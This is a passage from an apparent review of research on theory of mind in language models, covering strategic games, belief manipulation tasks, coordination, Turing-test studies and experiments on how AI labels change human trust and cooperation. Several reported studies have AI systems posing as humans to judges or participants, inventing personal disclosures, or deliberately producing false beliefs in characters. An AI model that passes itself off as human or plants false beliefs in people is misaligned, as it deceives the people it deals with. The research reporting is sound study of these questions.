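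In one game, the inspection game, people and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program playing the employer. The program used a version of influence learning that the researchers had fitted to earlier human play. The 67 people in this game thought the employer was a real person. Three of the language models played both with and without predicting the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-5 played only without this prediction step, because it reasons before it answers anyway.

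Each round paid either the full amount or nothing, so the average payoffs can be turned into the share of rounds that paid.

| Player | Choosing only | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | |
| People | 54.5% | |

An employee who tossed a coin to decide whether to work would have been paid in half the rounds on average, whatever the employer did. Without a prediction, three of the models were paid much less often. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could learn to inspect them while they kept shirking.

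Predicting the employer's move before choosing their own helped all three models, but apparently not because their predictions were good. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Much of the gain probably came from the models no longer making the same choice every time, which made them harder to exploit.

Sohail and colleagues then asked which rule best described each player's choices. The candidates were learning only from one's own rewards, tracking how often the employer inspects, influence learning, and a fixed tendency to work that never changes. In influence learning, the player updates her forecast that the employer won't inspect like this:

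new forecast = forecast + *η* × (error in predicting the employer) + *κ* × (employer's error in predicting her)

The player can't see what the employer expected, so she has to estimate the employer's error. If *κ* is zero, she only tracks the employer's moves.

Influence learning best described the behaviour of the people and of GPT-5. It also best described GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they predicted first. DeepSeek moved from learning from rewards to tracking the employer. Sohail and colleagues count influence learning as second-order mentalizing, whereas *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* treats it as a way of managing without mentalizing. The fit shows that GPT-5 took account of its own effect on the employer, but not whether this involved representing what the employer believes.

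The best of the four descriptions can still fit a player poorly, so the researchers let each winning rule play the game and compared its behaviour with the original player's. For people, the rule came close on how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. The rule for DeepSeek without predictions worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek itself. The rule for GPT-5 was about right on work and earnings but switched in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself.

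### Adjusting to opponents of different depth

In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues varied how deeply the opponent reasoned. People played 40 rounds against each of three programs, at levels 0, 1 and 2. Each copy of GPT-5 or DeepSeek played only one of the programs. For the language models, they replaced the names of the moves with J, Q and Z, because models tend to choose some of the usual names more often than others.

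GPT-5 earned more than people and more than DeepSeek against all three programs. It was the only player that did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, gaining about 0.06 points a round for each extra level. People earned about 0.03 points less a round for each extra level, and DeepSeek earned 0.23 less. Asking DeepSeek to make a prediction first halved this decline but didn't raise its average payoff, so the benefit seen in the inspection game only partly carried over.

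To see how players adjusted, the researchers used a model called CHASE to estimate, in each round, what level a player thought the opponent was at. The ideal is to reason one level deeper than the opponent. GPT-5 did this more often than anything else against all three programs. People and DeepSeek did it clearly against level 0, only partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

These estimates are somewhat indirect. In 45% of rounds, CHASE gave no level a probability above one half, and the researchers excluded those rounds. After they adjusted for CHASE's extra complexity, a different recursive model fit GPT-5's play better. Players who adjusted correctly more often also didn't reliably earn more, which is surprising if adjusting wins the game.

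GPT-5 could also see the last ten rounds and take as long as it needed, whereas people had three seconds and relied on memory. Sohail and colleagues accept that giving people the same record would make the comparison better. GPT-5 clearly won more against these programs under these conditions, but part of its lead may have come from having a better record of past rounds rather than from deeper reasoning.

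### Winning, forecasting and tracking beliefs

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against Devaine and colleagues' learners. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers could look up at every point in a game how likely the opponent was to hide behind the tree and what it expected the other player to do. They could therefore score a language model separately on its winnings, its forecast of the opponent's next move, and its report of what the opponent believed.

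A player can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the hider has a 55% chance of going behind the tree. A seeker who puts the probability at 51% and one who puts it at 99% will both look behind the tree and win equally often, though one forecast is off by 4 percentage points and the other by 44. With only two options, a seeker can choose the best move as long as the forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true probability.

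The same thing happened when Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. The researchers measured its results against the level-2 learner as wins minus losses over 50 rounds. As seeker it went from −13.5 before the training to +2.3 afterwards, and as hider it improved from −14.4 to −1.2. Another version, trained to write out its prediction as well as its move, also played better. But its forecasts on six recorded games were off by a typical 36 percentage points, compared with 23 for someone who always answers 50%. (These typical errors, and the ones below, are root mean squares.)

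Training the same model directly on the hider's probabilities cut its typical error from 28 points to 10, as long as the researchers told it its opponent's type and settings. In a later set of games, removing this information raised the error from 11 points to 23. Leaving it out of half the training examples closed part of the gap, though forecasts for the level-0 opponent got worse.

To test whether this weakness was limited to small models, Xie and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026. They gave it records of games and asked it to forecast the next move, sometimes with a report of the opponent's belief as well. Over 24 games, the forecasts were typically off by 25 points without the belief report and 24 with it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The belief reports were off by 16 points, whereas always answering 50% would have been off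 by 11.

The records contained enough information for better forecasts than GPT-5.4's. The researchers trained a predictor on other games, and it forecast the same moves with a typical error of 14 points. Unlike GPT-5.4, the predictor had been trained on this task, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.4 should have matched it.

The researchers took 54 decisions from six recorded games and compared GPT-5.4's choices with the best available move. The model did far better when they gave it the opponent's actual belief.

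| Belief that GPT-5.4 had to work with | Best move chosen | Typical error in forecasting the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 21 points |
| The opponent's actual belief | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 12 points |

Beliefs taken from other games led to clearly worse choices than the correct beliefs did, so the content of the belief mattered, not just having a number to work with.

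However, choosing the best move takes little reasoning once the belief is known. If the hider expects the seeker to look behind the tree, the hider will probably go behind the wall, so the seeker should look there. Xie and colleagues accept that a simple rule like this could use the supplied belief. The hard part is working out what the hider expects, and the researchers had already done that for the model.

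GPT-5.4's difficulty doesn't seem to come from the recursive learners' arithmetic either. In a separate test, the researchers gave it the exact rules and let it build on its own earlier calculations, and it computed the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. It could follow a known method of reasoning but couldn't reliably work out from play what its opponent was thinking.

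Asking models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own had mixed effects in live play. GPT-5.4 first had to state the opponent's strategy and next move, and the best reply. Against the level-2 learner, this improved its result as hider by 9 points per 50-round game, while the gain of 1.7 points as seeker could have been chance. The same kind of instruction lowered Qwen2.5-32B's result by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. Sohail and colleagues found a benefit for all three models in the inspection game, but the Qwen result shows that the benefit isn't general.

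### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Sohail and colleagues report that GPT-5 adjusts to how deeply its opponent reasons, while Xie and colleagues report that a later OpenAI model can't reliably say what its opponent believes. The contrast may be partly due to the different models and games, but even the same model in the same game could produce both results.

Sohail and colleagues used players' choices to infer how deeply they model their opponents. A recursive model will describe a player's moves well if they look like those of someone reasoning one level deeper than the opponent, however the player arrived at them. Xie and colleagues think such fits are useful for comparing descriptions of behaviour but need not identify the process behind it. A language model might recognise the pattern in an opponent's replies and respond well without estimating any belief. It would then do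 well on behaviour matching, but we still wouldn't know how it chose its moves.

Inaccurate belief reports don't prove that GPT-5.4 knows nothing about its opponent, because it might use information that it can't turn into an accurate percentage when asked. A goalkeeper, similarly, may dive the right way far more often than she can explain what the striker was expecting. But GPT-5.4's choices on those 54 decisions improved so much when it was given the correct belief that it can't have been making full use of an equally good estimate of its own.

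People might not do well on this test either. Neither Devaine and colleagues nor Sohail and colleagues asked their human players to put a number on what the opponent expected, and Xie and colleagues tested no people. Devaine and colleagues conclude that people mentalize in hide-and-seek mainly from how well recursive models fit people's choices, and Sohail and colleagues have the same kind of evidence for GPT-5. If that evidence is too weak to show that GPT-5 reasons about beliefs, it is also too weak to show that people do, unless other evidence supports it. There is some other evidence, such as what participants said afterwards about adapting to their opponent, but people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately.

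An experiment could better distinguish players who track an opponent's beliefs from those who rely on past patterns by using opponents whose moves look alike until some event changes what they believe. Only the players who track beliefs would then change their moves. Xie and colleagues suggest something similar, because in their two-option game different beliefs and simple habits often lead to the same choice.

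### Changing beliefs, coordinating and sharing blame

A player who understands beliefs should also be able to change them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave language models goals such as getting one character to believe that another is in the break room. The models couldn't persuade the characters by talking, so they had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to control what each one saw. The researchers ran 600 such tasks with six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had 40 people do them by dragging figures around a screen.

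GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to do better than the people. Its results varied more when the researchers changed the setting of the same problem, for example from a hospital to a wedding, which suggests that it relied partly on the details of the story. Both people and models succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. GPT-5 passed 74 false-belief tasks in the action version but failed them as questions, and did the reverse on 62 others. Answering questions about a belief and causing it are different enough, at least for this model, that a score on one is a poor predictor of a score on the other. The characters always went where they were told, though, so the tasks were easier than controlling what real people see.

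Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether two copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Each copy has a profession and has to pick the same word as its partner from a list of four. For instance, a chef and a chemist might see "saucepan", "molecule", "salt" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "salt" is the natural choice because it suits them both. If only the chef knows his partner's profession, he should choose "molecule", since the chemist has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, each should set aside his own profession and pick the neutral word, "house".

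Of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, even this model did poorly unless it was instructed to think about what its partner knew. The weaker models often treated information that only they had as though both players had it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the word lists and judged the models' reasoning, which may have given it some advantage. The success rates, however, depend only on which words the players chose.

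Players may also have to decide who was responsible for a shared result. Okada, Garg and colleagues (*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 2026) paired 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, in a foraging game and compared them with 764 people who had played it earlier. Each player chose how far to move towards a predator for a larger reward. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices, and each player then divided the credit for a success, or the blame for a failure, between the two of them.

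People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's gap was only 0.03. Both people and the model moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk, so they would have looked alike in a comparison of average choices. But people also responded to their partner's latest move, compromising when the partner had just compromised, and Okada and colleagues found no reliable sign of this in the model. The model's answers about blame also did little to predict how far it would compromise, so they would be a poor way to find out how it treats a partner.

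None of these five papers tested the strongest public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). The newest models they tested from each company were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No one has yet tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on the same game with the same reasoning settings, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the contrast between the two main studies comes from the models.

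## Whether people's attributions can serve as a test of the machine

All these tests score a model's answers or moves. Researchers could instead ask the people who play against a model whether it seems to have a mind, which is roughly how people judge one another. Two philosophical views imply that the players' answers would be evidence about the machine.

### From attribution to mind

One view extends Dennett's intentional stance to say that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable by someone who assumes you have them. If a player predicts a chess computer well by assuming that it wants to win, then on this view it does want to win. Dennett didn't go this far in his 1971 paper, because he thought it beside the point whether the computer really has beliefs. The view also needs a higher standard than successful prediction, or it implies that a thermostat wants the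 room to be at 65 degrees.

Even if the view is right, people's attributions are good evidence only if people attribute intentions to a machine when this helps them predict it, and they don't always do so. In Terada and Yamada's study, students were slower to exploit a rule-following program when they thought its moves came from a man. Someone who holds this view should therefore measure how well people predict the machine, and doesn't need to ask them whether it has a mind.

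The other view comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1948 report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we see it in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) discusses the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's reading of Turing, in which whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on how the judge responds. On some accounts, colour is similar, so a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, even if it doesn't under a green lamp. Likewise, on Proudfoot's reading, a machine is intelligent if it seems so to ordinary judges in the right conditions.

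Turing's conditions were those of the imitation game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. The machine does well if judges often choose it instead.

One objection is that intelligence is not like colour. Whether a program tracks where Sally thinks the chocolate is seems to be a fact about the program, like whether it can multiply. By the standard of computation matching, no judge's impression could settle it. Turing also remarked in 1948 that we are less tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. If judges' impressions determine whether a machine is intelligent, it could stop being intelligent once they had read its program, even if its answers stayed the same. Turing wanted judges who weren't experts on machines, which avoids this problem but makes the verdict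 depend heavily on who the judges are.

Pantsar objects to the conditions of the usual test, in which the person only has to be herself while the machine has to deceive the judge. It isn't clear, he argues, why deception should be the mark of intelligence. He proposes placing an AI in a community whose members interact regularly and don't know that a test is under way. The AI passes if they can't identify it as a machine after enough interactions, though developers shouldn't build it to pass. This removes the contest and the suspicious judge, but the result still depends on what the members happen to notice.

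A machine can also seem intelligent or human without having theory of mind. It might seem intelligent because it knows a lot, or human because it makes spelling mistakes, but neither requires it to infer what anyone believes.

A more practical difficulty is that, in experiments, attributions change with the partner's label even when the moves stay the same, so they measure the observer at least partly. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment, people gave worse terms to players labelled AI, although all of these players were human. The label changed how people treated a partner without changing the partner's mind, so that treatment can't be taken as a measure of the mind.

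Attributions can still be useful despite the effect of a label. If that effect were constant, researchers could subtract it. They could also remove the label.

### Judges who don't know who is who

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, removed it. In each of 1,023 games, a judge chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some judges were students at the University of California San Diego, and the rest came from Prolific, an online recruitment service. The language models played either with brief instructions or with the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves off full stops and doesn't pretend to know much. The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the person.

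| System | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's success from 36% to 73%. It told the model how to write, which is different from giving it a better grasp of what the judge was thinking. The researchers had chosen this persona because it did best among five sets of instructions in earlier trials, so they had already worked out much of what judges take for human. Jones and Bergen think it makes no difference whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote its instructions, since a company could train a model to behave this way without such instructions. That is reasonable if the question is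 whether a machine can pass for a person, but for theory of mind it matters who worked out what the judges expected.

A score of 73% also shows that GPT-4.5's conversations differed from people's. If the two had been indistinguishable, judges would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the real person in 73% of the games, so the judges were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

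Their explanations suggest how this happened. The judges mostly mentioned writing style and how the conversation flowed, and they tested the other side's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Judges who get no label supply their own, based on their ideas of what an AI is like. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. They add that the model had to seem more human than a real person each time, which superficial tricks alone can't explain.

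In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to tell a person from a machine. The person's and the machine's texts may not differ, or they may differ in ways the judge doesn't use. They collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to the Strange Stories, a theory-of-mind test that asks about characters who lie, joke or misunderstand each other, and kept only the answers that earned full marks. Each of 3,824 people then read one story with a person's answer and a model's answer. Half were asked to pick the AI's answer, and half the person's. The models also did this task.

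The table gives each group's sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing and negative for judges who are usually wrong. Because there were so few judgements of each pair, the highest possible sensitivity was about 2.6.

| Judges and answers | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
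| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 harder to detect than GPT-4, but a simple statistical model could still detect both using 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It identified the source correctly 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4 wrote much longer answers than people did. GPT-5 didn't, but people judging its answers still treated length as a clue. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become more informative, while GPT-5 used both when it was the judge. So people's poor performance reflects how they judge at least as much as it reflects how GPT-5 writes.

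People also did better when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the person's, even though the two tasks are the same because each pair contained one answer of each kind.

Because all the answers had full marks, the judges could not compare how well people and models understood the characters, and had to decide on other grounds. Even if nobody had been able to tell GPT-5's answers from people's, the evidence that it understood the stories would still have been its marks. Zhao and colleagues also compared the clues that judges mentioned with the ones that predicted their choices. For people judging GPT-4, the two matched only moderately. The match was worse when GPT-5 was the judge. For example, it reported taking detail as a sign of AI, but tended to judge detailed answers to be human. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on what judges say about their decisions.

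*Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* (2020) describes an experiment in which 66 students played a survival video game for 30 minutes with the chat switched off, so typing errors couldn't reveal whether a partner was human. Their partner was another student, a simple program that returned gifts and attacks but never started an exchange, or a "social" program that estimated whether the student would cooperate or compete. The students knew they would have to say afterwards whether the partner was human.

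Of the 22 students who played with a person, 10 thought their partner was human, compared with 7 of 22 for the social program and 5 of 22 for the simple one. The paper notes that the social program's 32% is above the 30% that people often use as the pass mark for a Turing test. With 22 judges, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 53%, and only 45% of the students who played with a person thought their partner was human.

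Students took social engagement as a sign that their partner was human. Among those who thought their partner was human, 43% mentioned that it had interacted with them, compared with 7% of those who thought it was an AI. But many of the real people had interacted little, and their partners took this as a sign that they were not human. The social program approached students more than they approached it, yet some found its behaviour random, and on average students trusted it less than a human partner. It was the only program with a model of the other player, but it received just two more votes than the simple program. Students could not see whether a partner had predicted their next move, only whether it came over to help with a rabbit.

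### Crossing the real partner with the stated partner

Blind judging removes the label without measuring its effect. An experimenter can measure the label's effect by varying who the partner really is separately from who participants think it is. Some participants play with a person and others with a program, and half of each group get the wrong label. Suppose people cooperate at the following invented rates.

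| | Told "human" | Told "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Really a person | 60% | 50% |
| Really a program | 72% | 54% |

The label effect is the average drop from the first column to the second. Cooperation falls by 10 points with the person and 18 with the program, so the label effect is 14 points. The behaviour effect is the average difference between the rows. Cooperation is 12 points higher with the program than with the person when both are labelled human and 4 points higher when both are labelled computer, so the behaviour effect is 8 points. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, 18 − 10 = 8 points, which means the computer label reduces cooperation more with the program than with the person.

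The program's play raises cooperation by 8 points on average, and labeling a partner as a program lowers it by 14. An experimenter who used only truthful labels would see 60% cooperation with the human and 54% with the program, and would wrongly conclude that people cooperate less with the program because it plays worse. Since the two effects interact, no single correction can remove the label's effect, which is 10 points for one partner and 18 for the other.

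The behaviour effect at least depends on what the machine does, but it doesn't measure theory of mind. People may cooperate a good deal with a program that plays tit-for-tat, even though the program doesn't model their minds.

### Experiments that vary identity and disclosure

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) used this design. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a learning program called S++, and were told, truly or falsely, which it was. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with other people, mostly because cooperation between people declined over time. Telling people that they were playing with a program reduced their cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, more than its whole advantage. As in the invented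 table, a comparison using only true labels would have made the better partner look worse.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier moves. People therefore seem to have responded differently to the same moves. Globig and colleagues found the reverse for forecasts. Their description of an AI changed people's first expectations but not how they learned.

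In a long game, the label can also change how the partner plays. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff and tries less hard for mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. When people knew S++ was a program, they defected more and the estimate fell further. Some of the ten points may therefore reflect a change in the program's play.

The researchers tried to remove the bias by telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the program as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

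Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the changing partner in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* by preparing all the partner's replies in advance. In their experiment, 334 German students exchanged answers to personal questions with what they thought was a live partner. The replies came either from real students or from six student characters generated in February 2024 by PaLM 2, a Google language model. Either kind of reply could be labelled "human" or "AI". Participants felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, but only when the label was "human". They felt less close and wrote shorter answers when the label was "AI".

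The AI's characters disclosed more about themselves, which probably explains their advantage, but PaLM 2 had made those disclosures up. If closeness were evidence of a mind, the evidence would be stronger for the invented students than for the real ones. The human replies came from only six people, so a different six might have changed the comparison between the sources, though not the effect of the label.

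Having people decide before they see the partner do anything isolates the effect of the label. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment with 2,905 participants in which ChatGPT sometimes made a decision for another participant, who still received the payoff. In some conditions, people made two choices, one in case the other person had decided and one in case ChatGPT had. They cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 56% of the time when the person decided and 49% when ChatGPT did, and trusted the other side with money 74% and 62% of the time, respectively. Making the two choices one after the other may have exaggerated the gap by drawing attention to the difference between the person and ChatGPT.

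In other conditions, people weren't told who had decided. They knew that the other participant could hand the decision to ChatGPT, and 41% of decisions went to it. They still treated the unknown partner much as they treated a person. If they had given weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had decided, their choices should have fallen somewhere between those they made with a known person and those they made with ChatGPT.

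People still make assumptions about a partner when the label is withheld. The participants here seem to have assumed by default that their partner was human, whereas the video-game players, who expected to be asked about this, took most real people for programs. What a blind test measures depends partly on how suspicious the judges are.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a label can also help a machine. In each round of the game, a "selector" asked two candidates a question, read their replies, and then either invested 10 points in one of them or kept the points. The investment tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how much of the 30 points to return. The study had 975 participants, and those in mixed groups met both human candidates and bots running on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

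In the first study, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and people 11.4. The bots' replies were also more than twice as long, and a selector who always took the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that had one. But the selectors didn't know there were bots, and they chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%. They expected similar returns from both, because they gave people some of the credit for the bots' generosity and blamed the bots for people's meanness.

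This first study resembles Pantsar's community test on a small scale. The bots blended in, in the sense that the selectors' choices didn't separate them from the people, even though they behaved very differently. A community's failure to pick out a machine may therefore show only that its members aren't keeping track.

In the second study, some selectors saw icons showing which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, these selectors chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, although they didn't expect the bots to return less. By the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. The icons discouraged them from choosing bots at first, but later helped them learn which kind of candidate returned more.

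S++ never recovered from its label in 50 rounds, while the bots recovered in about five. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues showed selectors what both candidates had decided in every round, which let the selectors compare bots with people directly. Participants in the 2019 experiment had only one partner, so they couldn't make that comparison. However, Jiang and colleagues never put a bot's icon on a person, so their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behaviour. The selectors who came to prefer bots had learned that bots pay well, but this doesn't show whether they credited the bots with good intentions.

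People's choices and attributions can also support different conclusions about whether an AI label matters. In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, the label hardly affected contributions. Yet in the survey afterwards, participants with an AI-labelled teammate reported slightly less pressure to conform to the group, and most said they wouldn't blame the AI for a failure.

### Human scores depend on beliefs about the opponent

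People's scores vary because they play differently depending on who they think the opponent is, yet benchmarks often compare a model's score with people's as though the human score were fixed. Devaine and colleagues' participants were right slightly more than half the time when they thought they were playing a person, and slightly less than half the time when they thought the same programs were slot machines. A model that was right exactly half the time would do worse than people in the first case and better in the second.

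The guessing game has the same problem. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students, like many of the models Kim tested, chose lower numbers when they thought their opponents were AI. If students played students and models played models, the models would look like deeper reasoners, but part of the gap would come from what each group expected of its opponents.

Descriptions of the other player affect models in other games too. In the trust game that *Social Priors* (2026) describes, a language model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. After ten exchanges in which the other player always reciprocated, models trained in what the paper calls the antisocial condition sent $7.30 to someone described as a person, but $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. Models from the prosocial condition sent about $8.60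 to both.

Researchers who compare people with models should therefore tell both the same thing about their opponent, and report what they told them. The simplest honest description is that the opponent is a program that adapts to the player's moves. People may play less well when told this than when told the opponent is a person, so researchers who want to know the best that people can do should test them with both descriptions. If they want to know how a model would do in place of a person in a real setting, they should use the description that players in that setting would have.

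People and models given the same instructions may still have different expectations of their opponent. Some people doubt what researchers tell them, and a model may have picked up assumptions about human and AI players from its training. Before the first round, an experimenter could ask people and models to predict the opponent's opening move. If the predictions differed, those expectations might explain part of any later gap in scores.
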